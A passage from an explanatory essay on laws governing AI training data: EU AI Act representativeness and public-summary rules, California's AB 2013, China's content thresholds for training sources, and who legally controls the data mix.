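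Article 10 doesn't specify whether data should match the proportions of the population or contain enough examples of every group. Representative data also wouldn't have stopped the pneumonia detector from relying on which hospital a scan came from, because a training set with the right number of patients from each hospital would still have linked Mount Sinai's scanners to disease. The article separately requires developers to look for biases and gaps in their data, which could reveal such a link if they thought to compare hospitals.

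Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer with an unrepresentative dataset can, for instance, give extra weight to examples from an underrepresented group. They also point out that checking representativeness takes the whole dataset or a large random sample, which disclosure laws don't require developers to release. Regulators can check more than the public can, because Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives them access to the data of high-risk systems where they need it.

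### Why general-purpose models get a different rule

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so its data has no particular population to represent. People use the same model to draft contracts in Lisbon and debug code in Seoul, and next year's users may want something else. Matching the data to the future mix of requests is not always best either, as the example of law and chemistry questions showed.

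The Act therefore requires these developers to provide information but doesn't set a standard for the data. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, and adopt a copyright policy. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties but must still publish the summary.

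A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's chatbot will have to meet Article 10 for the tool, but it can't inspect the trillions of tokens the chatbot was trained on. The Commission expects the public summary to help such companies assess how diverse the data are.

### What the official template requires

Developers must use a template that the Commission published in July 2025. It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires different amounts of detail for different sources:

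| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether such agreements exist, and the type of content |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the developer collected | Names of its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), dates, types of content and the most important websites |
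| User data | Which products it came from, and the type of content |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |

The developer reports how much text it used by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. One dataset in the middle range can be 10,000 times the size of another. The notice states that developers don't have to disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". The section on processing covers copyright and the removal of illegal content, but developers don't have to explain how they filter for quality.

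A summary can therefore be complete without giving the share of any source. Under the template, the summaries for Shukor and colleagues' four models could all have listed the same sources, even though the different proportions of those sources led to very different exam scores.

The duty applies to models released since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly but won't check whether the developer used a particular book or article.

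### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. OpenAI ticked the highest size range for text, images, audio and video. It named only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and did not say which versions it used. Its own crawler collected pages from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI also trained the model on data from users of products such as ChatGPT, examples by experienced professionals, and synthetic data from three of its earlier models and various specialised ones.

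OpenAI's disclosure does not state how much of the text is Chinese, comes from state media or describes AI. In the entry on languages, OpenAI claims "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". It does explain one choice, saying that it generates synthetic data for languages, subjects and tasks where specialised text is scarce.

OpenAI listed categories of websites, such as patent repositories and "community and general-interest sites", instead of naming the main sites it crawled. The European Commission's notice leaves some room for this by asking for the main domain names in "summarised narrative form", although a footnote requires a list of the top 10% of domains by amount of content, and the Commission's *General FAQ* repeats that requirement. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still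 missing* reported that no developer had named the specific sites it crawls.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the public summaries of training content for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe the method, a weighted list of 242 checks, in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The checks measure *transparency*, which is whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and *usefulness*, which is whether people can find, understand and act on it. In January 2026, the researchers found no summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none.

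| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The lab also marks developers down for leaving optional fields empty, so a low grade doesn't mean that a developer broke the law. A developer with little to disclose can earn a high grade easily, as with Bria AI, which reported training its image model only on licensed data. Still, the best grades went mostly to small or publicly funded teams, so a lack of resources can't explain why the largest companies were vague.

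The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### California's AB 2013

California's own disclosure law, AB 2013, passed in 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since January 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of information that developers must post on their websites, including where the data came from, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned or modified them. Unlike the EU's rule, AB 2013 provides no template for these disclosures.

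An early version of California's AB 2013 required "a description" of the datasets. Shen and colleagues write that after industry objected, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a general range. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level".

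OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes all of the company's systems together in five short paragraphs. It gives the size of the data only as "trillions of tokens". Google's statement is similarly brief and covers everything from advertising to Gemini. Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three, but Shen and colleagues judge that none is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

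Developers also face weaker enforcement in California than in the EU. AB 2013 doesn't assign an agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general can probably sue under a general unfair competition law, which has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025 to overturn the law. It argued that the required disclosures would destroy its trade secrets and force it to speak, in violation of the US Constitution. A federal court ruled against the company in March 2026, and xAI is appealing, as Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, reports.

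### The dispute over disclosure

The argument for disclosure is partly about rights. Authors who refused to let their work be used for training can't tell whether a developer respected that refusal unless they know which sites the developer collected, and privacy regulators can't tell whether it used sensitive data. The argument is also about understanding models. Researchers could trace Tülu 3's odd habits to particular datasets because Ai2 had published them, but outsiders can't do the same for Claude, or measure how much state media a commercial chatbot learned from.

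Orr accepts these aims but doubts that lists of sources will achieve them. A list shows what went into a dataset but not why, or what the developer left out. For example, the rules that determine which pages a crawler fetches first can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Developers also make many decisions by trial and error and later describe them as an orderly process, which hides the points at which someone could have objected. Orr concludes that more detailed lists wouldn't make developers accountable unless developers also explained how and why they built the data.

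Orr is right about the present summaries, but developers could easily supply some of the missing information. A developer could report each source's share of the data and the fraction of pages that each filter removed, without reconstructing its reasons for those choices. Researchers could learn much more about a model's likely behaviour from these figures than from a list of sources. The figures would still not reveal small sets with large effects, such as 250 planted documents or the few hundred examples behind some of Tülu 3's behaviours. To find those, researchers would need to examine the data or test the finished model.

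Someone also has to check that disclosures are accurate. Shen and colleagues compare summaries of AI training data with American food labels, which transparency advocates often cite as an example to follow. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content, and the agencies responsible later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Training-data summaries are harder to check because a model may be unable to reproduce a text it learned from.

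Developers' main argument for secrecy is competition. In its lawsuit, xAI called California's law a roadmap for rivals. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, note that developers used to publish more, and attribute the change to competition and a wish to avoid liability. Shen and colleagues also point to liability. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books gives their writers evidence for a lawsuit, so a small fine for disclosing too little may cost it less than disclosing the books.

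The argument that disclosure would help competitors is strongest for the mixture weights. Ye and colleagues' experiment suggests that a well-chosen mixture saves a lot of training, and a rival could simply copy the proportions. The Commission accepted this argument when it left the exact mix out of the template. The argument is weaker for the names of websites, since anyone can crawl the web. But the mixture weights are also what outsiders would most need to predict a model's behaviour. A developer could give them to regulators in confidence, and Article 53 already provides for confidential technical documentation.

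### China's rules on content

European and Californian law mostly lets developers choose their training text, provided they respect copyright and privacy. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which apply to services for the public in China, regulate the content of the training data.

Article 7 of the measures requires developers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and take steps to make their data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans output that incites people to overthrow the state. Developers must explain the sources, size and types of their training data to regulators who ask, but not to the public.

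In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee added numerical thresholds for training data in a technical document known as TC260-003. Developers must sample a source before collecting data from it, and may not use it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The document's list of such content begins with violations of core socialist values. Developers must then filter the data they collect using keywords, classifiers and human checks. Reviewers must find at least 98% of items acceptable in a random sample of at least 4,000 from the finished collection. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

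The 5% limit applies to whole sources, so it can remove far more than the banned text. If 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles break the rules, the developer must discard the other 94% as well. A developer that uses foreign sources must also combine them sensibly with domestic ones. This requirement is closer to a rule about proportions than anything in the EU or Californian law, although it sets no figure.

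By the mixture formula, such filtering can change a model's answers without adding any favourable text. If 60 of 100 documents on a subject give the official view and a filter removes 35 of the other 40, the official view's share rises from 60% to 92%. This control is more direct than state media's influence on foreign chatbots, which operates only through the text that developers happen to collect.

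### Who has a legal say in the mix

Developers have by far the most control over the composition of training data. Outside China, they may choose, filter, repeat and generate text in any proportion, within the limits of copyright, privacy and similar laws. From December 2027, developers of high-risk systems for the EU will also have to justify their choices in light of the system's purpose.

EU regulators can demand documents and fine developers, but the rules for general-purpose models don't let regulators order a developer to change its mix of training data. China's regulators can keep entire sources out of training data.

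Rights holders can license their text or refuse to let developers use it. EU copyright law generally allows companies to mine text from the web unless the owner has reserved that right, and Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to have a policy for detecting and respecting such reservations. Owners commonly reserve the right through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should not access. OpenAI states that its crawler obeys the file and that the company also applies these signals, where available, to public datasets. In the United States, the power to refuse depends partly on whether courts treat training as fair use, which remains in dispute.

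Even where the law lets publishers refuse to have their text used for training, copies of an article on other sites may still reach the training data. A publisher can't easily check, because developers don't name the sites they crawl, and the Commission only recommends that they answer questions about this. Licences can also be mislabelled. *The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets that found the wrong type of licence in over half of cases. A publisher that does keep its text out loses influence on the models, as newspapers with paywalls do.

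Chatbot users can often opt out of having their conversations used for training, as OpenAI allows. As with a data strike, this matters mainly when one group, such as speakers of a particular language, opts out more often than others, because that group's requests then make up a smaller share of the next model's training data.
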